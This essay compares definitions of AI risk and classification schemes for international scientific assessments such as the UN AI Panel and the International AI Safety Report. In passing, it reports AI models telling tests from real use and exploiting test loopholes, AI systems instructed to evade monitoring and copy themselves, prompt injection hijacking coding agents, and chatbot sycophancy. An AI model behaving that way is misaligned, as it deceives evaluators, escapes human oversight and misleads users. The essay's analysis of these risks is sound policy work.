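# Agreeing on a definition of AI risk and on capability thresholds for international scientific assessment

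## What an international scientific assessment of AI does, and why it needs a definition of risk

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and code, or operating a computer. ChatGPT is a familiar example. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in 2025, estimated in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, and the Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable of these. Most governments therefore have to make decisions about AI without being able to examine these models themselves.

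International scientific assessments exist to help with that. A group of experts, with a mandate from governments, reads the research on AI and summarises what it shows, how sure anyone can be, and where the experts disagree. Two such assessments are under way, the UN Panel's and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England.

Both bodies write about the risks of AI, so their experts have to define "risk" before they can decide which evidence to read. They have to settle whether it covers only documented harms or also harms that more capable systems might cause later, and whether a biased hiring tool belongs on the same list as an engineered pandemic. Governments and scientists give different answers, most of all about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

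### The two bodies

At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat, according to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025. Two shorter updates followed, the second in November 2025 (International AI Safety Report, *Second key update*, 2025). More than 30 people wrote the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February 2026. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts, as did companies and civil society groups, but the writers kept full discretion over the content.

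The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and may not work for the UN. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN neither reviews nor approves their findings, according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

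The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Panel published its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the loss of human control, on 21 September. It plans to publish its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

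The Safety Report and the UN Panel have separate mandates, but they share people and sources. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A government should therefore give their agreement somewhat less weight than it would give two independent opinions.

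Neither body may tell governments what to do. The UN resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Safety Report likewise makes no policy recommendations. Experts may tell a government that a certain kind of test misses dangerous behaviour and describe how other industries deal with similar problems, but they may not say that the government should copy one of those industries. The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options and recommends none of them.

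Assessment can be hard to separate from advice, though. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option" and wrote that "more sustained processes are needed". A government that wants to keep the UN out of AI would read those statements as advice.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, gives a reason to accept the rule against making recommendations. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. Because the experts cannot recommend anything, much of their influence on policy comes from choosing what to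 count as a risk.

### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies call their central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The UN Panel emphasizes the danger of waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

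Some of the delay comes from ordinary publishing time. The February 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so it was about two months behind when it came out. Even a short delay matters because AI is advancing quickly. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows roughly threefold to eightfold between annual reports.

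Other evidence stays inside companies. The Panel found that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Some of the published evidence also conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

More years of data could clear up the employment question, and a government that reacted late could still help the affected workers. With biological weapons, however, the first conclusive evidence of the danger might be an outbreak. The Panel reports that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, and that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

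If "risk" covers only documented harms, an assessment will always come after the damage, but if it covers everything that someone can imagine, the experts have no grounds for leaving anything out. Bengio and colleagues took a position in between. For risks from future capabilities, they accept modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis as evidence, and they point out where that evidence is limited.

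### Hazard, risk and the words around them

A dog in a public park illustrates the basic terms. The dog is a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm, regardless of how likely that is. The harm would be an injury, for example to a child the dog bites. Likelihood is the chance of a bite, which is meaningful only for a stated period and group of people. Severity is how bad the injury would be, from a bruise to a death.

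The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the probability of a harm from developing, deploying or using AI, combined with the severity of that harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, uses nearly the same definition, though there are competing ones.

A dog's capability is what it could do. A mastiff, unlike a small terrier, can break an arm. Its propensity is what it tends to do, such as snapping when a stranger startles it. Many mastiffs are gentle, so nobody can judge the likelihood of a bite from the breed alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes this point about AI. Testers have to find out what a system can do in order to identify the hazard, and what it tends to do in order to judge how likely harm is. In deliberate misuse, the relevant propensity belongs partly to the user.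 When a criminal asks a model to write malware, the bad intent is the criminal's, and the model contributes its ability and its tendency to comply.

A safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. Keeping a dog on a lead makes a bite less likely, and vaccinating the dog against rabies makes a bite less dangerous. Safeguards for AI include restricting who may use a model, monitoring what they do with it, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

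A dog does not know that it is taking a temperament test, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about a dog.

### What depends on the definition

A change in the definition of risk first changes which research an assessment reviews. The 2025 Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 report dropped all four when it narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. The change was meant to concentrate the report on the areas with the most uncertainty and leave the broader social effects to others, including the UN Panel. It was not based on a finding that the four problems had eased.

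The Panel has a wider scope, covering seven domains that include child safety, culture and the environment, but its mandate excludes military AI. The Panel interprets this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse that involves the military. It can therefore review studies of a terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen, but not studies of a state weapons programme using the same chatbot.

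Definitions also determine which harms count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The UN Panel counts some machine translation errors as life-threatening. In its example, a sentence about intravenous antibiotics, translated into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, became "You have been given intravenous insecticides". A single error like this falls far below the developer's threshold, and a great many of them could reach it only if someone added them up.

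Google DeepMind's researchers ruled out adding up harms in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a passage in which they wrote that a harm that happens regularly is not severe for their purposes. The reviewers, who were examining the company's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers, complained that the argument did not formally define severe harm. They said they would expect a definition to use specific patient outcomes in medicine and a scale of injuries in the car industry.

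Findings are also harder to compare over time when definitions change. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hopes that its scientific character will make its findings comparable across regions, but that requires terms to keep the same meaning. In February 2026 the Safety Report described loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. In September the Panel defined it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and warned that the conditions for it had come together that summer. The situation may well have worsened in those seven months. But the September definition is also broader, because it does not require that control be hard to regain, so a government comparing the two documents could not tell how much of the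 difference came from changes in AI and how much from the wording.

Finally, the definition affects what anyone can ask governments to do. If the risk lies in the model, a government can require tests before release. The Panel holds that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. A government that agreed would also have to watch what happens in hospitals and banks after release.

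Salvaggio (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The Panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. The criticism is too strong for the report as a whole. The Panel names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval, and it discusses at length how few firms control the technology. Still, definitions tend to be reused more widely than the text around them, and the Panel's own wording reflects earlier language from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act.

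### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about AI risk is easier to follow when three questions are kept separate: what counts as a risk, how large it is, and how much of it is acceptable.

In the park, someone first has to decide whether the rules cover only bites, or also cyclists who swerve and children too frightened to play. People can then use hospital records and advice from a few vets to estimate how many bites to expect in a year and how bad they will be. They have to judge separately whether that number is tolerable, given how much people enjoy letting their dogs run, because a dog owner and the parent of a toddler could agree on every figure and still vote for different rules.

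In the procedure that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes, safety engineers already set an acceptable level of risk as a separate step from identifying and assessing hazards. The Google DeepMind researchers took a similar view of harms that fall between everyday harms and human extinction. They wrote that society should decide which of these are severe, "guided by its collective risk tolerance".

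Researchers can do a good deal to inform that decision. They can estimate what a stricter limit would cost, compare a risk from AI with the risks people already accept when they fly, and show who bears the harm and who gets the benefit. The UN Panel found that many AI harms fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged, while the wealth from AI is highly concentrated. Plenty of people would accept less risk on those terms, but how much less is a value judgement that the finding cannot settle.

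Deciding what counts as a risk also involves values, though less obviously. Evidence can establish that some users of AI companions grow lonelier, or that models work well in a few languages and badly in thousands. Experts must also judge whether either is a harm that belongs in an international assessment. They can't avoid this judgement when they decide what the assessment will cover, so the best they can do is state it openly.

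AI companies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. The Panel found that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but that the developers define those thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. An assessment body can report this to governments, but its mandate does not allow it to propose its own threshold.

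## What the word "risk" means in the competing definitions

The International AI Safety Report describes a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Many of the officials and scientists who read it learned a different meaning of the word. For investors, risk includes the chance of an unexpectedly high profit. Some disciplines use the word only when every part of a risk has been quantified, while climate scientists use it even when no number exists. Two readers can therefore agree with the same sentence about AI risk but understand it differently.

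### Five definitions

The broadest definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what people expected, good or bad, so the definition also covers a model that proves more useful than its developer hoped. Likelihood can be a number or a description, based on measurement or judgement. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary page from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces an ISO note under which uncertainty includes not knowing the likelihood itself. A harm can therefore count as a risk even if nobody can assign it a probability.

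The trouble with this definition is the word "objectives". ISO wrote the standard for organisations managing the risks they face, and a company's objectives need not include the health of people who have never used its products. Experts writing for 193 governments would have to say whose objectives they meant. The wording may also change, because a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in committee draft.

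ISO has a second definition, for product safety, in Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international standards. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines risk by combining how likely harm is with how severe it would be. This definition excludes benefits and the company's point of view. The Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity, and "harm" is not among the 68 terms that Article 3 defines. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk", partly by how long the effects last and whether they fall on a particular group. The final Article 3 has no such definition.

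Even the probability of harm depends on which event one chooses, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Suppose one conversation in ten million with a chatbot ends in serious harm to the user. The probability is tiny for any single conversation, but if people hold 100 million a year, about ten will end in harm, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. A developer and a regulator could therefore quote very different probabilities for the same chatbot and both be correct.

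The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrowed from both traditions. *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Those consequences may be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. When only bad consequences are considered, risk combines harm and its likelihood, as in the EU definition. The harm can affect anything from one person to the planet. NIST (2026) has since drafted a successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence), and asked for public comments.

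The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had existed for three decades when its members tried to agree on a meaning of "risk" across their working groups, which had used the word inconsistently. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) sets out the resulting guidance, which did not go through the IPCC's formal review. It defines risk, at its core, as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems", and adds that people value different things and so will not all regard the same consequences as adverse. The definition excludes unexpected benefits. IPCC authors need not give a probability, but they must give some sense of how uncertain the harm is and where the uncertainty lies.

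For harm from climate change itself, the IPCC defines risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With floods, the flood is the hazard, the people and buildings in its path are exposed, and their vulnerability is how badly they would suffer, which depends on things like construction and early warning. More frequent floods do not by themselves mean more flood risk, and Reisinger and colleagues note that river management has reduced the risk in many parts of the world. In the park, the people walking past the dog are exposed, and a toddler is more vulnerable than an adult.

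The IPCC's definition also covers the risks of responding to climate change, such as a biofuel policy that raises food prices abroad. An equivalent definition for AI would include the risks of badly designed regulation as well as the harms that regulation targets. The other definitions allow this but don't require it.

Engineers have a more mathematical definition. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of "triplets", each made up of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The same list without the probabilities is the hazard.

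### Expected harm

A list of triplets is hard to compare with another list, so people often reduce each to one number. They multiply the probability of every scenario by its damage and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to keep estimating the risk of AI systems as they change, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm.

In one invented case, faulty medical advice from AI is certain to kill 100 people every year. In another, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 10 million. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year in both cases (1 × 100 and 1/100,000 × 10,000,000), so by the formula they are equally bad.

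The two risks do not look equal over a century, because the advice kills 10,000 people, while the pathogen has about a 99.9% chance of killing nobody and about a 0.1% chance of killing at least 10 million. Kaplan and Garrick rejected "probability times consequence" as a definition for this sort of reason. They preferred "probability and consequence", and drew risk as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much.

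Averages can also mislead when the harms are smaller. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes two situations with the same average score of 0.85, on a scale where scores below 0.8 count as harmful. A harmful result is over 60% more likely in the situation where scores vary more.

I would not throw the formula away, though, and neither did Kaplan and Garrick, who warned mainly about the information it loses.

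The formula stops a government from ignoring the pathogen merely because it is rare, but its greater weakness is that it needs a probability. Suppose experts know only that the yearly chance of the pathogen attack lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The expected toll then ranges from 1 death a year to 10,000, or from a hundredth of the expected toll of the faulty advice to a hundred times that toll.

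Averaging over the range does not solve the problem, because people with the same evidence can still get different answers. Someone who considers every probability in the range equally plausible gets about 5,000 deaths a year. Someone who considers every power of ten equally plausible gets about 1,100, and someone who picks the middle power of ten gets 100 again.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

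The definitions classify these cases differently, and the certain deaths turn out to be awkward as well.

| Definition | 100 certain deaths a year | Pathogen, probability in dispute | Pathogen, no estimate at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Not a risk if everyone expects them | Risk | Risk |
| EU AI Act | Risk, with a probability of 1 | Risk, but someone must choose a figure | Unclear |
| NIST | Risk | Risk | Risk of unknown size |
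| IPCC guidance | A known harm or trade-off | Risk | Risk, if authors can describe the uncertainty in words |
| Kaplan and Garrick | Damage without uncertainty | Risk, with a spread of possible frequencies | Hazard |

A scenario describes only how an attack might unfold. Adding an estimate of the damage makes it what Kaplan and Garrick would call a hazard, and adding a probability, however rough, makes it a risk. If committee members each have their own probability, each member sees a risk, but they share only the scenario and the damage estimate, which make up a hazard.

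One reason to keep such harms out of an assessment is that a range from 1 to 10,000 can justify almost any policy, since governments will quote whichever end supports what they already want to do. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* reports a stronger objection from Stirling, who called risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes "irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading". Reisinger and colleagues illustrate the worry about endless imagined harms with the example of leaving the house, which could always lead to something bad but which nobody would call a risk that needs managing in normal times.

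Experience will not settle the probability soon. Kaplan and Garrick treat the fact that something has never happened as evidence, but that evidence is weak when the record is short. At the usual 95% confidence, three years without a pathogen attack rule out only yearly probabilities above about 63%. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

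The case for including these harms also starts from this ignorance. NIST states that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that it is high or low. Leaving the pathogen out gives it the same weight as a probability of zero, the one value that every expert in the example rejects. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, because he did not know about the snake.

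A rule that admits only agreed probabilities would also let anyone, including a company with a product to sell, block an estimate by disagreeing with it. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same probabilities, but that seems too optimistic for rare events, where evidence is thin and the answer depends heavily on each person's initial assumptions. Aven (2010) avoids this problem by defining risk without probability, as events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both.

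The arguments for including harms without an agreed probability are better. Stirling's objection counts against inventing a precise figure, but an assessment can include a harm without one. The worry about endless imagined harms is more serious, but requiring an agreed probability is a poor way to filter them out. It would be better to ask for a specific causal path to the harm, some evidence for the steps, and a statement of which steps nobody has tested.

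### Stating uncertainty without one number

The simplest alternative to a single figure is a range, as long as the authors say how they will use it. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a cautious regulator uses the upper end and knowingly overestimates the risk, while one who wants to spare companies unnecessary rules uses the lower end. That choice is a value judgement, so an assessment body should publish both ends and let governments choose between them.

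In their fuller method, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of risk curves. An expert can use these curves to make statements such as "we are 90% confident that attacks killing a million people or more happen less than once in 5,000 years". This separates how often something happens from how sure anyone is about it. They also add an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and give it a probability.

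Experts can also spread their probability over levels of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The catastrophic level included outcomes with either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead gives several million deaths as its example of a catastrophe.

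Paté-Cornell (2025) describes qualitative assessments that use words instead of numbers, calling a risk "small" or bigger than another risk. Such descriptions are easy to agree on because each reader can interpret them differently, so Reisinger and colleagues require authors to explain them. For example, "high risk" might mean that at least a stated number of people face water shortages.

They also point out that a scientist can be highly confident that further warming will increase a risk, but much less sure at what temperature the risk becomes high. The same difficulty applies to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Experts who agree that more capable models make a pathogen attack more likely may not know which model is capable enough to worry about.

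Finally, an assessment can describe the path to a harm and estimate each part of that path separately. *Dark Speculation* (2025) combines written scenarios with estimates of how often an event occurs and how much is lost each time. It cites a RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Such an exercise can show where the groups' plans fail, but not how many such groups exist. Experts can often agree on where the plans fail while still disagreeing about the overall risk.

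### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance and severity of a harm in a world that contains the AI system. Marginal risk is the part the system adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. One component of marginal risk is uplift, the help that AI gives a person with a harmful task. The IPCC makes a similar distinction. It generally assesses the additional risk from climate change, not the total risk to a forest or a city, which also depends on things like pollution and inequality.

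Absolute and marginal risk can have opposite signs. An AI system that misses 5% of tumours does harm in absolute terms, but if the doctors it replaces miss 8%, its marginal risk is negative. NIST therefore asks for a human baseline when AI takes over human work, but acknowledges that this baseline is hard to construct because AI systems do the work differently.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack on a power grid is 1% without AI, and ten successive models each add 0.2 percentage points. The tenth developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 0.2 points compared with the models already on the market, even though the chance of an attack has tripled to 3%. If every developer reports only marginal risk against the latest competitor, none of them will report the total increase.

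Loss of control is a special case because its marginal risk and absolute risk are the same when measured against a world without AI, where no AI system can escape human control. A developer can make the marginal figure small only by comparing its model with other AI models.

A company deciding whether to release another model has good reason to ask how much risk that model adds, but a government deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs to know the absolute risk, whatever its source. The international assessments serve governments, so they should give the absolute risk where they can and state the baseline whenever they give a marginal risk.

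### Exposure in countries that use little AI

Neither figure measures how much of the harm will reach a particular country. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University concludes that places with little AI adoption face little AI risk.

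This holds only for harms that reach people through their own use of AI, and only roughly. Suppose 50% of hospital patients in one country rely on an AI translator, and 5% in another. The second country has a tenth of the exposure. But if the translator makes five times as many dangerous mistakes in the second country's language, that country suffers half as much harm per person as the first, and its patients who use the translator are in much more danger.

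Other harms do not depend on local use of AI. A pathogen made with AI's help in one country can spread to every other, and it would kill more people where hospital beds are scarce. Criminals can use AI to attack a hospital whose staff have never used it. A call centre can lose its contracts when its foreign clients adopt AI. A country with little AI may be as exposed to these harms as any other and more vulnerable to them, and it may have less say over the companies that build the models.

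Definitions that mention only probability and severity can accommodate differences in who is exposed to a harm and how well they could withstand it, but they do not prompt anyone to look for those differences. An author who follows the IPCC has to consider them. Fournier-Tombs expects the UN Panel to begin with global risks, and argues that it will also need national assessments to learn what effect these differences have and whether a country's policies work.

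## Sorting AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk

Experts who agree on what a risk is still need a way to group the risks they assess. The choice of categories can affect the assessment itself, because a harm may go unassessed if it fits none of them, or look more important than it is if it fits two.

The International AI Safety Report sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that a person intentionally uses AI to cause harm. A malfunction means that an AI system causes harm by failing or by behaving in ways nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and can arise even if every system works and nobody means any harm.

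### How the list shrank

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put four risks under malicious use: AI-generated content for crimes such as fraud and blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions are unreliable behaviour and loss of control. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

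The interim report of May 2024 already had the three categories, but it listed thirteen risks under them, and the January 2025 edition kept much the same thirteen. Both editions treated bias as a malfunction and listed six systemic risks: labour markets, the gap between countries in AI, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition kept all four kinds of malicious use, but of the six systemic risks, only labour markets still had a section. It also dropped the section on bias and added one on autonomy.

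Some of the missing subjects still appear in other sections. The pages on jobs discuss how AI could shift income from workers to shareholders and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that the edition reviews concentration of power, though none of its eight risk sections is devoted to it.

The 2026 edition makes these cuts to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is most uncertain. It also cites in support the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit and which singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as frontier risks. The declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, which the 2026 edition mostly leaves to others.

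"Emerging" risks include harms that already happen, such as criminals using cloned voices to trick people into sending money. The boundary of the category is also not very sharp. The 2026 edition covers "nudify" apps, which make fake sexual images from ordinary photographs and which schoolchildren have used against their classmates. It is hard to see why these apps count as being at the frontier of AI capabilities when biased hiring tools do not.

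### Three awkward cases

Malicious use covers harm that someone intended, malfunction covers harm from a system failure, and systemic risk covers harm that comes from how widely people use AI. Some events fit more than one category.

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, and under it they discuss cases where someone instructs an AI system to evade its developer's monitoring and copy itself to other computers. The deliberate instruction suggests malicious use, and the system has done exactly what it was told. Their choice is still defensible because the person may not intend to harm anybody. Some people, they point out, may want to free AI systems on principle or out of affection.

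In another case, an outsider hides instructions in a web page. An AI agent, a system that can plan and act with little supervision, reads the page while working for its user and follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that attackers using such methods got popular coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Prompt injection involves both malice by the outsider and a failure by the agent. The Safety Report describes these attacks in its section on reliability, under malfunctions, and discusses AI systems as targets again in its section on cyberattacks, under malicious use.

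Wrong medical advice from a chatbot can be both a malfunction and a systemic risk. Suppose a million people with the same symptom ask the same chatbot what to do, and all of them follow the same wrong advice. This reliability failure is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The risk is also systemic because the number of people harmed depends on how many use the chatbot and how readily they trust it. The Safety Report covers that trust under autonomy, as "automation bias", the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

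### Labels for causes and subjects

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem by giving each risk three labels. They collected published classifications of AI risk, extracted every risk, and recorded what each source gave as the cause. The labels cover the entity responsible (a human or an AI system), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). Each has an "other" option for risks that a source left unclear.

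They sorted the same risks by subject into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains divide into 24 narrower subdomains.

Any scheme that relies on intent would be difficult to apply to 31% of the risks in the database, because the sources did not clearly specify any intent. Another 34% were labelled intentional and 35% unintentional. The causal labels also attribute 39% of risks to humans and 41% to AI systems.

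The MIT AI Risk Repository holds over 1,700 risks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, still listed that December 2025 version as its newest in August 2026. The total counts entries from many overlapping lists rather than distinct dangers. An earlier version had 1,612 entries from 65 documents, and about 145 of those entries concerned a single subdomain, AI systems that lack capability or robustness. The total has more than doubled since August 2024, when it was about 770, but the researchers also added 31 documents in that time.

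Under this scheme, the wrong medical advice is an unintentional harm that an AI system causes after deployment. Its subject could be false information, overreliance or lack of robustness. In both the hijacked agent and the instructed escape, a human acts intentionally. The hijacked agent clearly belongs under security vulnerabilities. The escape is harder to place, but the closest match is probably "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", a subdomain that covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems.

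### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks mainly by where they originate. The original version divided them into risks inherent in the technology and risks from its application, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a category for "derivative" risks from AI applications, which China Daily describes as societal.

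In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in the new version of China's framework. A standards committee and the national computer emergency centre published it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but the committee has already turned parts of the earlier version into technical standards, including some for labelling AI-generated content.

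Version 2.0 covers weapons, freely downloadable models and humans losing control of AI in more detail. It states bluntly that AI diminishes the value of labour and greatly reduces demand for traditional work. It also warns that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn and do research independently.

They also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. This handles the medical advice example better than the Safety Report's categories do, because a million users can raise the grade of an inherent flaw without moving it to another category.

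The English translation of the Chinese framework uses "loss of control" differently from the Safety Report. The framework applies the phrase to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that authorities can no longer keep that knowledge from terrorists. In the Safety Report, a terrorist who gets such knowledge from a chatbot is engaged in malicious use, and loss of control means that people can no longer control the AI system itself. The Chinese framework covers that danger too, and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. A negotiator who searched both documents for the phrase could easily overestimate or underestimate how much they agree.

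### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" has a similar problem. In the Safety Report, it refers to the cause of a harm, which is widespread deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, for general-purpose AI models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The Act's usage depends on the size of the harm and the model it comes from, so the cause can be a single criminal.

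The difference has legal consequences. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models with systemic risk to identify, assess, reduce and report on those risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) defines systemic risk similarly and names four main kinds: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report covers all four, but puts loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use. Its systemic category includes job losses, which are not among the developer's four. If a minister asks whether systemic risk is rising, an adviser who uses the EU's meaning might talk about hackers, while one who uses the Safety Report's might talk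 about unemployment.

The UN Panel uses the term "systemic risk" more loosely. It calls sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, "a systemic risk". It also applies the term to collusion and conflict among AI agents, without defining it in either case.

### The UN Panel's seven domains

The UN Panel organises its findings by subject, in seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
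- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

These domains cover benefits as well as risks, so they are not categories of risk. They suit governments, which have separate ministries for health, labour and education. The drawback is repetition. For example, sycophancy appears in the security domain as a failure to make AI behave as people want, and in the domain on autonomy and child safety as a danger to people in mental distress.

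The table applies each scheme to the three cases. Bengio and colleagues discuss the instructed escape and the hijacked agent, and the UN Panel discusses hijacked agents. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | A person tells an AI system to escape oversight | Hidden text hijacks an agent | A million people follow the same wrong medical advice |
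|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction (loss of control) | Malfunction (reliability) and malicious use (cyberattacks) | Malfunction (reliability) and systemic risk (autonomy) |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional; dangerous capabilities | Human, intentional; security vulnerabilities | AI, unintentional; false information, overreliance or lack of robustness |
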